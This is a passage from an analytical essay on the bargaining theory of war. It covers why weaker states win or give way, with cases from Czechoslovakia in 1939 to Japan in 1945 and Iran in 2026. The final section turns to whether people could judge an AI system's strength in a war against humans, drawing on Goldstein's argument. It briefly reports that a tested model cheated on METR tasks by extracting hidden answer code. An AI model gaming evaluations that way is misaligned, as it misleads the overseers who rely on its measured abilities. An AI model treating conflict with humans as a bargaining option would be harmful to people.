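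However, strategy explains little of the trend. The last column of the table shows how often the weaker side would have won in each period if it had always won 24 percent of wars with matching approaches and 63 percent of wars with opposite ones.

| Period | Wars with opposite approaches | Weaker side's actual wins | Wins that the mix of strategies would predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 5.9% | 11.8% | 26% |
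| 1850–1899 | 10.1% | 20.5% | 28% |
| 1900–1949 | 16.1% | 34.9% | 30% |
| 1950–1999 | 22.2% | 51.2% | 33% |

The weaker side's share of wins rose by 39 percentage points, but the change in strategies predicts a rise of only about 6. The article and the book use slightly different sets of wars, but that could hardly explain the gap. Other changes, such as the spread of nationalism or of modern weapons, probably mattered more.

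Arreguín-Toft's classification of wars also favors the weaker side, because he counts stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side. He also counts a bombing campaign as an indirect attack on civilians if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after damage reports cast serious doubt on whether the bombing was working. He expects the stronger side to lose when it uses an indirect attack against a conventional defense, so his theory gets some credit for failures that helped put those campaigns in the indirect category.

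His measure of power is also crude, as he acknowledges. It multiplies population by troops, so a state with just over three times as many of each as its opponent counts as the strong side. It also leaves out technology. The data therefore show that a large advantage in people and soldiers often fails to bring victory, but not that states often lose wars that both sides had good reason to expect them to win. When the weaker side wins, it has usually done so by outlasting an invader that could go home, as North Vietnam did.

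### Iran in 2026

In February 2026, the United States was gathering its largest force in the Middle East since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 22 February, President Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff said on Fox News that Trump was "curious" why Iran had not "capitulated" under so much pressure. According to Oelofse and Ford (2026) in *Iran*, the United States demanded that Iran give up its enriched uranium, stop supporting militant groups in the region and accept limits on its missiles, while Iran offered some limits on its nuclear program in return for an end to sanctions. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said a written proposal would be ready within days.

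Iran was therefore willing to concede something, but not everything. On 19 February, Trump gave it 10 to 15 days to reach a deal. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, before even 10 days had passed, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes.

Araghchi had admitted that Iran could not hit the American mainland, so its leaders were not hiding the gap in strength. We can only infer why they did not give way, because their public statements were also part of the bargaining. If Iran had yielded, it might have avoided the attack and won relief from sanctions that had helped ruin its currency, but it would have given up the missiles that were its main means of striking back. It also had reason to doubt American promises, since Trump had abandoned the 2015 nuclear agreement while Iran was complying with it, and American aircraft had bombed Iranian nuclear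 sites in June 2025. At home, the government had killed thousands of protesters in January, and a public retreat could have encouraged its opponents. This fits Haun's argument but does not prove that these fears were decisive.

The United States could have gained limits on Iran's nuclear program and missiles from a deal without fighting a war. It had its own reasons to distrust Iran, which had kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites bombed in 2025 and was storing highly enriched uranium underground. American officials also gave some reasons for the war, including a change of government in Tehran, that Iran's rulers could not have satisfied without losing power.

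Iran could not win a conventional war, but it could make one damaging for everyone. It fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Gulf states. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which about a fifth of the world's oil had been moving. Iran only had to make the strait too dangerous for commercial ships, which it could do without defeating the American navy. The closure caused a worldwide fuel crisis.

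On 6 March, Trump wrote that there would be no deal except "unconditional surrender." Later that month, Iran rejected a 15-point American proposal and asked for reparations, guarantees against another attack and recognition of its sovereignty over the strait. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, but talks in Islamabad failed within days and the United States blockaded Iran by sea. On 17 June, they signed a memorandum that lifted both blockades and allowed 60 days to negotiate a final settlement. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after new attacks.

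By late November 2026, the war was in its tenth month. Iran had a new supreme leader, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, and had not capitulated. The crisis in the strait continued, and Iran's Houthi allies had widened the fighting in Yemen. The American military estimated that it had spent $48.3 billion on the war. The United States had narrowed its aims to reopening the strait and negotiating over Iran's nuclear program. Before the war, the strait had been open, and the two governments had been holding nuclear negotiations in February.

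## When have states given up without a battle?

Most real threats fail, although in Fearon's basic model a threat from a side that everyone knows is stronger always works. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 of them, or 41 percent. *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (Pauly and Weiss 2025) puts the historical success rate at 35 percent.

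Sechser counted only explicit demands for a material change, such as handing over land or letting in weapons inspectors. He left out threats made during a war and demands that the target accept the loss of something the challenger had already seized. He included threats that the challenger may have wanted the target to reject, because the target could not be sure of that at the time. He recorded the use of force separately, so some of the 87 targets may have given in only after some violence.

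| Kind of threat | Number of threats | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spends more than the target on its military | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger does not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Only the challenger has nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| Challenger has no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Challenger mobilizes or makes another show of force | 162 | 50% |
| No show of force | 48 | 12.5% |

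Challengers usually threaten weaker states, but challengers that outspent their targets succeeded less often than those that did not. These simple comparisons don't show that strength itself makes a threat fail. A state that threatens a stronger one probably has some other advantage or is asking for something small. A strong state can risk making a threat that will probably fail, because it can use force afterward. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann likewise find that nuclear states succeed no more often than others, even when they have nuclear superiority. They argue that using nuclear weapons would harm the challenger too much for the threat to be credible when its survival is not at stake.

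Threats with a show of force worked four times as often as threats without one. Seeing the force may have persuaded the targets, but challengers may also mobilize mainly when they care most about the demand.

American threats have done worse than average. The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain counted 19 and found that 55 percent succeeded during the Cold War but only 25 percent afterward. She argues that drones, contractors and a volunteer army have made war require so little sacrifice from the United States that threatening it no longer shows resolve. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, disputes three of her Cold War successes, which would lower the earlier rate to 27 percent. He also questions why anyone would doubt a threat that takes little sacrifice to carry out. In his view, limited force requires little sacrifice from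 the United States but a long ground war requires much more, and its enemies know it. In 2011, President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Gaddafi could see that the United States was strong but willing to use little of its strength.

### Taking land without asking for it

States often seize what they want instead of demanding it. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 seizures of territory between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a public threat led a state to hand territory over. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* points out that the 112 seizures come from 84 separate cases, because in 28 of them the target immediately tried to take the land back. That is still more than six cases of seizure for every cession.

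A sudden seizure, which political scientists call a fait accompli, leaves the victim to decide whether the land is worth a war. In two thirds of the 84 cases, the victim did not immediately try to retake it. Altman's later book covers 175 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book finds that challengers before 1945 often started a war to occupy a large area, whereas today they more often seize a small one and then try to avoid war. Small seizures resemble the gradual demands in Fearon's model, but some challengers misjudge what the victim will tolerate, and many wars since 1945 began that way. The side that seizes the land is not always the stronger one.

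### Four governments that gave way

The table compares four cases in which governments agreed to let in a much stronger foreign army. The troop numbers are approximate.

| Case | Forces | Demand | Time to decide | What the stronger side offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, March 1939 | A German division for every Czech battalion, according to Hitler | Accept occupation and incorporation into Germany | Under 3 hours | Autonomy and a Czech head of state |
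| Denmark, April 1940 | 40,000 Germans, 14,500 Danes | Accept occupation | About 2 hours | Respect for Denmark's territory and political independence |
| Baltic states, June 1940 | Over 400,000 Soviet troops, about 65,000 local troops | Form new governments and admit more Soviet troops | 6 to 10 hours | Formal independence under treaties signed in 1939 |
| Haiti, September 1994 | 20,000 Americans, 7,000 Haitians | Military rulers give up power | About a day and a half | Amnesty and up to four more weeks in power |

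Czechoslovakia was much harder to attack in 1938 than in March 1939, when Germany invaded. Military Review's *The battle for the Chayankov barracks* puts its army at 1.25 million people during the 1938 crisis. That September, Britain, France and Italy agreed at Munich to let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a border region that contained all of the army's defensive positions against Germany, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Annexation of the Sudetenland*. The Czechoslovak government then sent its reservists home. Its military intelligence learned of the 1939 invasion a few days in advance, but the foreign minister refused to believe it, according to Radio Prague's *March 15, 1939* (2019).

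President Emil Hácha met Hitler in Berlin at 1:15 a.m. on 15 March. According to the German minutes, held by the Nuremberg Trials Project as *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha*, Hitler said that his army would invade at six o'clock, so Hácha could decide only whether the Czechs would resist. He said that if they fought, their army would be gone in two days, and the German deaths would cause so much hatred that he could no longer grant them autonomy. As in the basic model, the Czechs could hope to keep only what Germany would give up to avoid a fight.

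Hácha replied that resistance would be foolish. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had also threatened to destroy Prague from the air (reproduced on the history site PHDN). The German minutes omit the threat, but Göring did not deny it when the British ambassador raised it with him that May (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Extract from letter from Sir Nevile Henderson to Lord Halifax*). Hácha gave in at 3:55, according to WW2DB's *15 Mar 1939*.

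In the *Agreement between Hitler and Dr. Hacha*, Hacha placed the fate of the Czech people in Hitler's hands, and Hitler promised them "the autonomous development of their national life." But Hitler had also told Hacha that Germany would tolerate no opposition in economic, military or political matters, which left the Czechs little autonomy.

Denmark's government had warnings of an invasion in early April 1940 but did not mobilize, partly because it feared provoking Germany. German troops were already crossing the border when the German envoy delivered his demands shortly after four in the morning on 9 April. The king and his ministers met while German bombers flew over Copenhagen. The army's commander, General William Prior, wanted to fight on, but the government ordered a ceasefire at about six, by which time sixteen Danish soldiers had died.

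Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania made their most important concession in autumn 1939. Under Soviet pressure, they signed treaties that let the Soviet Union station about 70,000 troops at bases on their territory, roughly as many as they had in their own armies. In June 1940, the Soviet Union gave all three states ultimatums, with a much larger force waiting at their borders. Lithuania's president, Antanas Smetona, wanted at least a token resistance, but most of his ministers and generals disagreed, and he left the country. All three governments accepted the ultimatums.

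In both Czechoslovakia and the Baltic states, an earlier concession had made later resistance much harder. Fearon's model of gradual demands allows for this, but it assumes that the weaker side foresees the whole series of demands. In 1938, many European leaders hoped that Germany would make no more demands after Munich.

Haiti's case depended much more on American resolve. The generals who had overthrown President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in 1991 always knew that the United States could defeat them. But in October 1993, an American ship carrying military trainers turned back from Port-au-Prince after an armed crowd gathered at the dock, which gave the generals reason to doubt American threats. The following September, President Clinton sent former president Jimmy Carter, Senator Sam Nunn and the retired general Colin Powell to negotiate with them while an invasion force assembled. On the second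 day of talks, one of the generals rushed in with news that American paratroopers were getting ready to take off. The Haitians agreed to terms that evening, when the paratroopers were already in the air, and Clinton called the planes back.

Haun argues that rulers usually refuse demands that would remove them. Haiti's generals accepted one, probably because they could expect to survive it. The agreement promised an amnesty, gave them until 15 October to step down, and did not require them to leave the country.

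### What happened to those who yielded

Denmark kept the most of what Germany had offered. Its king, parliament and courts continued to work under the occupation, and it held a parliamentary election in March 1943. That August, the government refused to introduce the death penalty for sabotage, and Germany imposed martial law. When the Germans tried to arrest Denmark's Jews in October, Danes helped more than 7,000 people escape to Sweden.

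The Czechs kept a president and a government, but both had very little power. Prague escaped the bombing that Göring had threatened. In March 1940, Hácha thanked Hitler for sparing the Czechs "the terrors of war," according to the German news agency dispatch in Papers Past's *German Report*. The agency was not an independent source. By then, Germany had closed the Czech universities. During the war, the Germans murdered nearly 80,000 Jews from Bohemia and Moravia, the Czech part of the country. Hácha died in a Prague prison in 1945, after the liberation.

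The Soviet Union annexed the Baltic states within two months of their giving in. In June 1941, it deported about 40,000 of their people, and the former presidents of Estonia and Latvia both died in Soviet captivity. Finland had refused Soviet territorial demands in 1939 and fought for three and a half months. It lost about 25,000 soldiers and a tenth of its land, but it remained independent. The comparison shows that giving in was not clearly the safer choice. It doesn't prove that the Baltic states should have fought, because Finland had more room to retreat and no Soviet bases on its territory.

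In Haiti, both sides largely kept to the agreement. The generals gave up power in October 1994. Their leader, Raoul Cédras, left for Panama, and Aristide returned. The United States even rented houses from Cédras.

Germany and the United States still needed something from the people who had yielded in Denmark and Haiti. Germany wanted Danish food and an occupation that required few soldiers, and Clinton wanted to restore Aristide without losing American lives. Once its troops were in control, the Soviet Union did not need the existing Baltic governments. This difference may explain why the promises lasted longer in Denmark and Haiti, though four cases are too few to establish a rule.

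### Afghanistan in 2021

In Afghanistan, the side that was stronger on paper gave way. In July 2021, President Biden said the Afghan government had 300,000 well-equipped troops against about 75,000 Taliban. The count of government troops was too high, partly because commanders had listed soldiers who did not exist. The first provincial capital fell on 6 August, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August after President Ashraf Ghani fled.

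In Afghanistan in the summer of 2021, many government garrisons surrendered after Taliban commanders or local elders offered them safe passage or money. The surrenders came at the end of a long war, and some cities saw heavy fighting. American forces were leaving, taking with them much of the air support and aircraft maintenance the army depended on. Many soldiers had gone without regular pay or supplies.

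A calculation shows how such an army can collapse. Suppose a garrison values holding its town at 1, surrendering on safe terms at 0, and fighting and being overrun at −4. If its chance of holding the town is p, fighting is worth p − 4(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than 0.8. A garrison that puts its chance at 85 percent will fight. If a neighboring town surrenders and the chance drops to 75 percent, the garrison should surrender too, even though it would probably have held the town. Its surrender then lowers the next garrison's chances of holding out.

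Whether Afghan soldiers fought the Taliban depended on whether each expected the others to fight. Estimates of the two armies' strength could not show that expectation, which changed within days. The Taliban promised an amnesty, but by mid-2023 the United Nations mission in Afghanistan had recorded at least 218 killings of former officials and members of the security forces.

### Venezuela in 2026

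Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, did not give way during months of American military buildup in the Caribbean, and American forces captured him in Caracas on 3 January 2026 in a raid that killed dozens of people. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and kept most of the government in place. Trump warned that she could fare worse than Maduro if she did not cooperate. Within weeks, her government had accepted American control over oil sales, opened the oil industry further to private companies and released some political prisoners.

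Only the second part is a case of concession under threat, and it followed an attack. Rodríguez had just seen what American forces could do, and the new demands let her and her colleagues keep their positions. Maduro had faced the same capability gap, but he would have had to give up power.

### What made the weaker side give way

In the four cases of capitulation, the weaker side could see the force about to attack it or had clear reports of it. Troop numbers alone were a poor guide, because the Germans in Denmark and the Americans in Haiti outnumbered their opponents by only about three to one on the ground but also controlled the air.

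Short deadlines left little time to organize a defense or look for help. Norway received similar German demands on the same morning as Denmark, but its government refused them. Norwegian guns and torpedoes then sank the cruiser *Blücher* on its way to Oslo, which gave the king and ministers time to escape the capital. Norway fought for two months with British, French and Polish help.

None of the four could count on an ally. At Munich, Britain and France had taken on responsibility for protecting Czechoslovakia, but they did not intervene in March 1939, as German History in Documents and Images' *The Occupation of Prague* notes. Germany had secretly agreed to leave the Baltic states to the Soviet Union, and its troops entered Paris on the day Lithuania received its ultimatum. Haiti's generals faced an invasion that the United Nations Security Council had authorized.

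The weaker side also had some hope of keeping its national government or its rulers' safety. But these conditions do not guarantee surrender, since Melos was in a similar position and refused Athens. Cases chosen because a government gave in cannot show how often other governments refused under the same conditions.

### Concessions that nobody recorded

Sechser points out that the standard datasets of disputes and crises may miss some explicit threats, because there is no crisis to record when the target complies immediately. His own data include such threats when he could find them. But like the counts of wars, his data leave out concessions made before any threat.

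*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* argues that if states can back out of a nuclear crisis early, those that remain tend to be well matched in commitment and capability, so their relative strength no longer predicts who will win.

Counting only threats leaves out the weaker states that give way before anyone threatens them. Suppose the weaker state does this in 60 of 100 disputes, and the stronger state makes threats in the other 40. If 36 percent of those threats work, about 14 more weaker states give way. A researcher who counted only threats would report a success rate of 36 percent, although the weaker side had yielded in about 74 of the 100 disputes. Nobody knows the real proportions. Finland is a likely example of a state that yielded without being threatened. In 1947 it declined American aid under the Marshall Plan for fear of angering the Soviet Union, which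 had not openly threatened to use force over it.

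## What made Japan surrender in 1945?

Japan began a war against the United States in 1941 and had lost it well before it surrendered. Its leaders fought on through the destruction of their navy, the loss of Okinawa and the burning of 66 cities. Between 6 and 9 August 1945, the United States dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan. Japan accepted the Allied terms on 14 August. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa told Stars and Stripes that "true defeat and surrender are two different things," because surrender takes a political decision. The records of that decision help explain what Japan, plainly the weaker side, was waiting for and why it gave in.

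### A beaten country with a plan

Japan still had more than six million men under arms. The historian Richard Frank describes its leaders' plan, called Ketsu Go, or "Operation Decisive," in his essay *Ending the Pacific War* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2009). Japanese staff officers worked out that the Americans would land first in southern Kyushu, because fighters based on Okinawa could reach it. Japan's leaders expected that if the army killed enough of the invaders there, American morale would break and Washington would offer better terms. In the bargaining model, Ketsu Go was an attempt to win a better deal by increasing the stronger side's losses from fighting.

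Japan's plan had some basis. American codebreakers tracked the Japanese buildup on Kyushu until it appeared that the attackers would not outnumber the defenders. Admiral Chester Nimitz had privately withdrawn his support for the invasion in May. On 7 August General George Marshall asked General Douglas MacArthur whether the invasion still made sense, and MacArthur said it did.

Japan also hoped that the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, would arrange a negotiated peace. In June the emperor's closest adviser, Koichi Kido, proposed terms under which Japan would give up its conquests and disarm for a time, but no foreign army would occupy it. The ambassador in Moscow, Naotake Sato, thought the effort was hopeless. According to the National WWII Museum's *Pretty Little Phrases*, he asked the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, what effect he expected from renouncing territory that Japan had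 already lost or was about to lose. Stalin had already secretly promised his allies to attack Japan within three months of Germany's defeat.

### From the Potsdam Declaration to the broadcast

On 26 July, the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration. It demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces, an Allied occupation and trials of war criminals, and it threatened "prompt and utter destruction" if Japan refused. It did not mention the emperor. Stalin had not signed it, and *Japan's Longest Day* (Hando, 1968) recounts that Togo decided to try Moscow once more before replying. The prime minister, Kantaro Suzuki, told reporters that Japan would ignore the declaration.

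The bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed at least 70,000 people immediately. The army would not accept that the bomb was atomic without an investigation. Navy leaders conceded that it might be, but doubted that the Americans had more, or more that were as powerful. Frank explains in the National WWII Museum's *To Bear the Unbearable* that Japan's own failed bomb program had taught its leaders how hard it was to produce fissile material. On 7 August, Togo telegraphed Sato to get an answer from the Soviets at once. The Soviets answered on the evening of 8 August with a declaration of war, and their troops invaded Manchuria within hours.

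The Supreme War Council, six men who could act only if they all agreed, met on the morning of 9 August. During the meeting they learned that a second atomic bomb had hit Nagasaki, where at least 39,000 people died at once. All six wanted to preserve the throne. Suzuki, Togo and the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, would have surrendered on that condition alone. The army minister, Korechika Anami, and the two chiefs of staff, Yoshijiro Umezu and Soemu Toyoda, also wanted Japan to avoid occupation, disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals. This is the usual account of the vote, though Frank allows that a fourth member may at first have backed the longer list of conditions.

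The cabinet could not agree either, so that night Suzuki put the question to Emperor Hirohito, who normally approved decisions his ministers had already made. In the early hours of 10 August, Hirohito chose the single condition. Japan then told the Allies it accepted the Potsdam terms as long as they did not reduce the emperor's powers as sovereign ruler. American officials saw that this wording would let him veto the reforms they planned. Secretary of State James Byrnes replied on 11 August that the emperor would be "subject to" the Allied supreme commander, and that the Japanese people would choose their own form of government.

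This reply divided the leaders again, and on 14 August Hirohito intervened a second time to accept it. That night a group of army officers killed the commander of the Imperial Guards division, occupied the palace grounds and searched for the recording of the emperor's surrender speech. They did not find it, senior commanders did not join them, and Japanese radio broadcast the speech at noon on 15 August. The commands in China and Southeast Asia, which had between a quarter and a third of Japan's troops, announced that they would not obey. At least five more days passed before Tokyo could be confident that all its forces would surrender.

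### The bomb or the Soviet attack?

Frank and the Japanese historian Sadao Asada argue that the atomic bomb did more than the Soviet attack to make Japan surrender. Much of their evidence comes from the two days between Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war. Asada holds that Togo asked the cabinet on 7 August to accept the Potsdam terms. On 8 August, by Togo's account, the emperor told him that the new weapon made it less and less possible to continue the war. That night, according to a memoir by the cabinet secretary, Suzuki said he would speak about ending the war at the next day's council. Frank adds that when the emperor explained his decision on 10 August, he cited conditions at home, poor defenses against invasion and the destruction from atomic and conventional bombing, but did not mention the Soviet Union.

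Hasegawa (2007) disputes nearly all of this in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*. Togo's memoirs mention no such proposal on 7 August, and he sent his urgent telegram to Moscow right after the cabinet meeting. On 8 August the emperor spoke of "bargaining" for better conditions, and Japan was then trying to bargain only with Moscow. Only one source reports that the emperor mentioned the atomic bomb on 10 August, and its author was not in the room. According to Suzuki's biography, the Soviet invasion finally convinced him that the moment to end the war had come.

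In an exchange of letters, *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, Asada answers that he trusts the Foreign Ministry archivist who compiled the record of the 7 August meeting. He also notes that the Japanese government systematically destroyed its papers before the occupation began, so the few that survive must be used carefully. That caution applies to both sides. Togo's telegram is still the best evidence of what he did on 7 August. It shows that Hiroshima had not yet made him give up on Soviet mediation, but not that the bomb left the emperor unmoved.

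Hasegawa's case rests partly on timing. The council did not meet for three days after Hiroshima, but met within hours of the Soviet attack. However, Suzuki had already tried to call a meeting about ending the war, which was postponed to 9 August because some of the military members had other commitments. Hasegawa replies that the council needed a new summons after the invasion. The delay suggests that the military did not see the loss of Hiroshima as an emergency, but the date alone cannot show that the Soviet attack caused the meeting.

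His evidence about the generals and admirals is stronger. The army's deputy chief of staff, Torashiro Kawabe, wrote in his diary that Hiroshima had seriously disturbed him. Two days later he wrote, "The Soviets have finally risen!" and admitted that he had misjudged them. Toyoda told American interrogators that the Soviet attack did more than the bombs to hasten the surrender. But on both days Kawabe still wanted to keep fighting, and he later said that he could not tell which shock had been more decisive. The emperor had to overrule the military leaders, so what shocked them most may not be what persuaded him.

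The emperor's two proclamations do not settle why Japan surrendered. His public broadcast of 15 August mentions the bomb but not the Soviet Union, while his 17 August proclamation to the armed forces mentions the Soviet Union but not the bomb. Frank argues that ending the war required both a decision to surrender and the obedience of the armed forces. In his view, the bomb moved the emperor, while the Soviet attack helped persuade commanders overseas to obey, since it threatened them directly. This plausibly explains why the two texts differ, but the government wrote both to persuade an audience, so neither is a reliable guide to the emperor's motives.

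The Soviet attack also gave Japan a reason to hurry. On 13 August, when Anami asked for more time, Suzuki said that the Soviets would soon take Manchuria, Korea and Hokkaido, the northernmost main island. He wanted to end the war while Japan could still deal with the United States. Yonai gave a different reason on 12 August, when he called the bombs and the Soviet attack a godsend because they let the government stop the war without admitting that it feared unrest at home. For leaders like him, who already wanted peace, either shock could serve as the excuse.

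### The plan to resist an invasion

The political scientist Robert Pape argues in *Why Japan Surrendered* (1993) that Japan gave in because its leaders lost confidence that they could defend the home islands, and that civilian suffering had little to do with the decision. The blockade and the loss of Okinawa had weakened the defense, and the speed of the Soviet advance in Manchuria showed how badly Japan's army might perform. Ward Wilson argues in *The Winning Weapon?* (2007) that Japan could still hope for Soviet mediation or a bloody battle on the beaches after Hiroshima, but that neither was possible once the Soviets invaded.

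The emperor's complaint about poor defenses supports Pape, but the army's leaders did not agree that their plan had failed. Umezu told the emperor that the Soviet attack was unfavorable but did not invalidate Ketsu Go, and Anami insisted to the end that the army could inflict terrible losses. The bomb may also have damaged the plan by removing the need for a battle on the beaches. Suzuki said in December 1945 that a country with such a weapon would no longer need to land. Army planners rejected this because they thought the Americans would still invade and could hardly use the bomb where the two armies were close together.

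A simple calculation shows why these causes are so hard to separate. Suppose Japan's leaders valued a better peace at 1 and complete conquest at 0. Before August, they might have seen a 20 percent chance of getting the better peace through Moscow and, if that failed, a 25 percent chance of getting it by inflicting heavy losses on an invading force. Suppose also that the bomb lowered the second chance to 10 percent and the Soviet attack reduced the first to zero.

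| What has happened | Chance through Moscow | Chance through battle if Moscow fails | Value of fighting on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shock | 20% | 25% | 0.40 |
| The bomb only | 20% | 10% | 0.28 |
| The Soviet attack only | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Both | 0 | 10% | 0.10 |

A leader who valued the Potsdam terms at 0.3 would fight on before August but surrender after either shock. One who valued them at 0.05 would fight on even after both, as Anami and the chiefs of staff wanted to do. With these numbers, the bomb alone is enough only if it lowers the chance of success in battle below 12.5 percent. In effect, Hasegawa thinks the bomb barely changed that chance, while Asada and Frank think it mattered a great deal, at least to the emperor.

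### Would Japan have surrendered anyway?

In 1946, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the effects of bombing, concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably before 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or any plan to invade. Many later critics of the atomic bombings relied on this claim. The historian Barton Bernstein checked it against the Survey's own evidence and found it unsupported. Hasegawa agrees, and says that the testimony the Survey collected points overwhelmingly to the importance of the bombs and the Soviet attack.

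Hunger might eventually have forced a surrender, but there is little reason to share the Survey's confidence that Japan would have surrendered before November. On 13 August, American commanders shifted the bombing campaign toward Japan's railways, which would probably have caused a mass famine, and the emperor's circle already feared a revolt. But papers for a conference in June had warned the leaders that vast numbers of people would starve by 1946, and the conference still approved fighting to the end.

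Hasegawa thinks the Soviet attack would almost certainly have ended the war before 1 November even without the atomic bombs, but that the two bombs would not have done so without the Soviet attack. Bernstein also thought an early surrender quite probable after Soviet entry alone. Asada says such speculation lacks credibility. Hasegawa's claim about the bombs is the less secure of his two, because the United States expected to have seven more before November and he admits he cannot say what effect they would have had.

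### The emperor's place in the terms

Some American officials thought a promise about the throne might end the war sooner. Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Japan, told President Truman in June that failing to clarify the emperor's future would prolong the war. Secretary of War Henry Stimson's draft of the Potsdam Declaration offered Japan a constitutional monarchy, but Truman and Byrnes removed the offer. According to the historian Paul Ham, Byrnes feared the American public would "crucify" Truman for softening the terms. Officials also worried that Japan would take a concession as a reason to bargain for more.

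*Was There a Diplomatic Alternative?* quotes MacArthur's biographer, who thought that a promise to keep the emperor might have made the bombs unnecessary, since Japan eventually surrendered on the understanding that he would stay. The cables from July are evidence against this. Sato told Togo that the best Japan could hope for was unconditional surrender with the throne preserved, and on 21 July Togo rejected that too. Even after Hiroshima and the Soviet entry into the war, half of the council wanted three more conditions. Hasegawa concludes that a promise, together with Stalin's signature on the Potsdam Declaration, would have strengthened the leaders who wanted peace but might not have been enough.

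In the calculation above, a promise that raised the value of the Potsdam terms from 0.3 to 0.45 would make the first leader surrender before either shock, but it would do little to persuade a leader who mainly feared occupation. Byrnes's reply in August also promised less than Japan had asked for. Hirohito accepted it, perhaps partly because the Americans needed him to get his armies to disarm. They kept him on the throne and used his authority during the occupation. As in Denmark and Haiti, the stronger side still needed something from the side that had yielded.

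### Could a demonstration have worked?

In June 1945, a committee of bomb-project scientists in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, proposed showing the weapon to the world in a desert or on a barren island. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reproduces the Franck Report and the government's response. The scientists were mainly concerned about what would follow the war, because they thought a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race and make international control of the weapon much harder.

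A panel of four senior physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied on 16 June that it could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials who discussed the idea later recalled the objections that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft, and that they might move Allied prisoners into the target area if they knew where it was. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, wanted at least to warn Japan, but he did not change the policy. *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory* summarizes Bernstein's explanation that officials saw no reason to look for alternatives because the bomb seemed a legitimate weapon by the standards of the time.

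Frank argues that a single demonstration could never have persuaded Japan's leaders, because even the destruction of Hiroshima did not convince the navy that the Americans had more bombs. This argument is strong for the military but weaker for the emperor, since Frank also believes that the Hiroshima bomb had persuaded him by 8 August. An explosion on an empty island would have frightened him less than the loss of a city, but nobody can know whether it would have changed his mind.

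A demonstration of the bomb is a costly signal, but it could have revealed only part of what Japan didn't know. The United States had already burned dozens of cities, so Japan had little reason to doubt its willingness to use a new weapon. Japan could not see how many bombs the United States had. A second explosion three days after the first was evidence that there were more. War Minister Anami told his colleagues that the Americans might have over a hundred, but he still argued for fighting on. In fact, the Americans could not have dropped a third bomb until after 19 August.

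## Could people tell that an AI system was stronger than they are?

After Hiroshima, Japan's leaders knew what an atomic bomb could do, but not how many the United States had. To judge the strength of an AI system, people would have to know what it can do on tests, what it could do in a conflict, and what it would choose to do. A system might do very well on tests but lose a conflict because it needs people to keep its computers running, or it might be able to win but have no tendency to fight. Researchers have measured test performance far more than the other two.

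### Why the odds would be hard to estimate

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that people and AI systems of roughly human-level power would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. He gives seven reasons why an AI system's chance of victory would be hard to estimate, some more convincing than others.

Nobody knows how to convert an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. Measures of states' strength have the same problem. The usual ratio of two states' capabilities predicts who wins a dispute barely better than random guessing.

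A conflict with an AI system might be mainly about information and control of computer networks, and people have little experience with such conflicts to help them judge each side's strength. But states also misjudge familiar kinds of war, as Russia did in 1904.

Biological and chemical weapons may not affect AI systems, but people can work that out in advance, just as they can with a data center's need for electricity. It is harder to judge the strength of a system that is far better than people at some things and worse at others.

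People and AI systems have never fought a war, so neither side has past results to learn from. This is probably Goldstein's best reason, and it worsens several of the problems behind the other reasons.

People cannot reliably work out an AI system's plans from its internal workings, and this matters most when there are no past results to judge the system by. A chess player can expect to lose to a computer without understanding its strategy, because the computer has already beaten better players.

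**Unfamiliar situations.** AI systems can behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in which people tested them. A war would be such a situation, so it would be seriously difficult to judge a system's strength beforehand, though the system could also fail unexpectedly.

Goldstein suggests that AI systems may make decisions in nanoseconds. Today's language models usually take seconds or longer to answer, and testers can time them. If a future system were much faster than people, they would at least know which side had the advantage in speed.

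Uncertainty does not by itself cause war. If people and an AI system both thought they were equally likely to win, they could settle even if both were wrong. Goldstein therefore adds three reasons to expect them to disagree about their chances: they may interpret evidence differently, either may bluff, and people may refuse to believe that an AI system could be a serious opponent.

Suppose people are certain they would win a war against an AI system, the system estimates its own chance of winning at 0.3, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The two estimates add up to 1.3, which exceeds 1 by 0.3. This excess is greater than the combined loss of 0.2, so no deal is possible. If the system estimated its chance at 0.15, the excess would be 0.15 and the two sides could still settle.

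### How much a score depends on the test

METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

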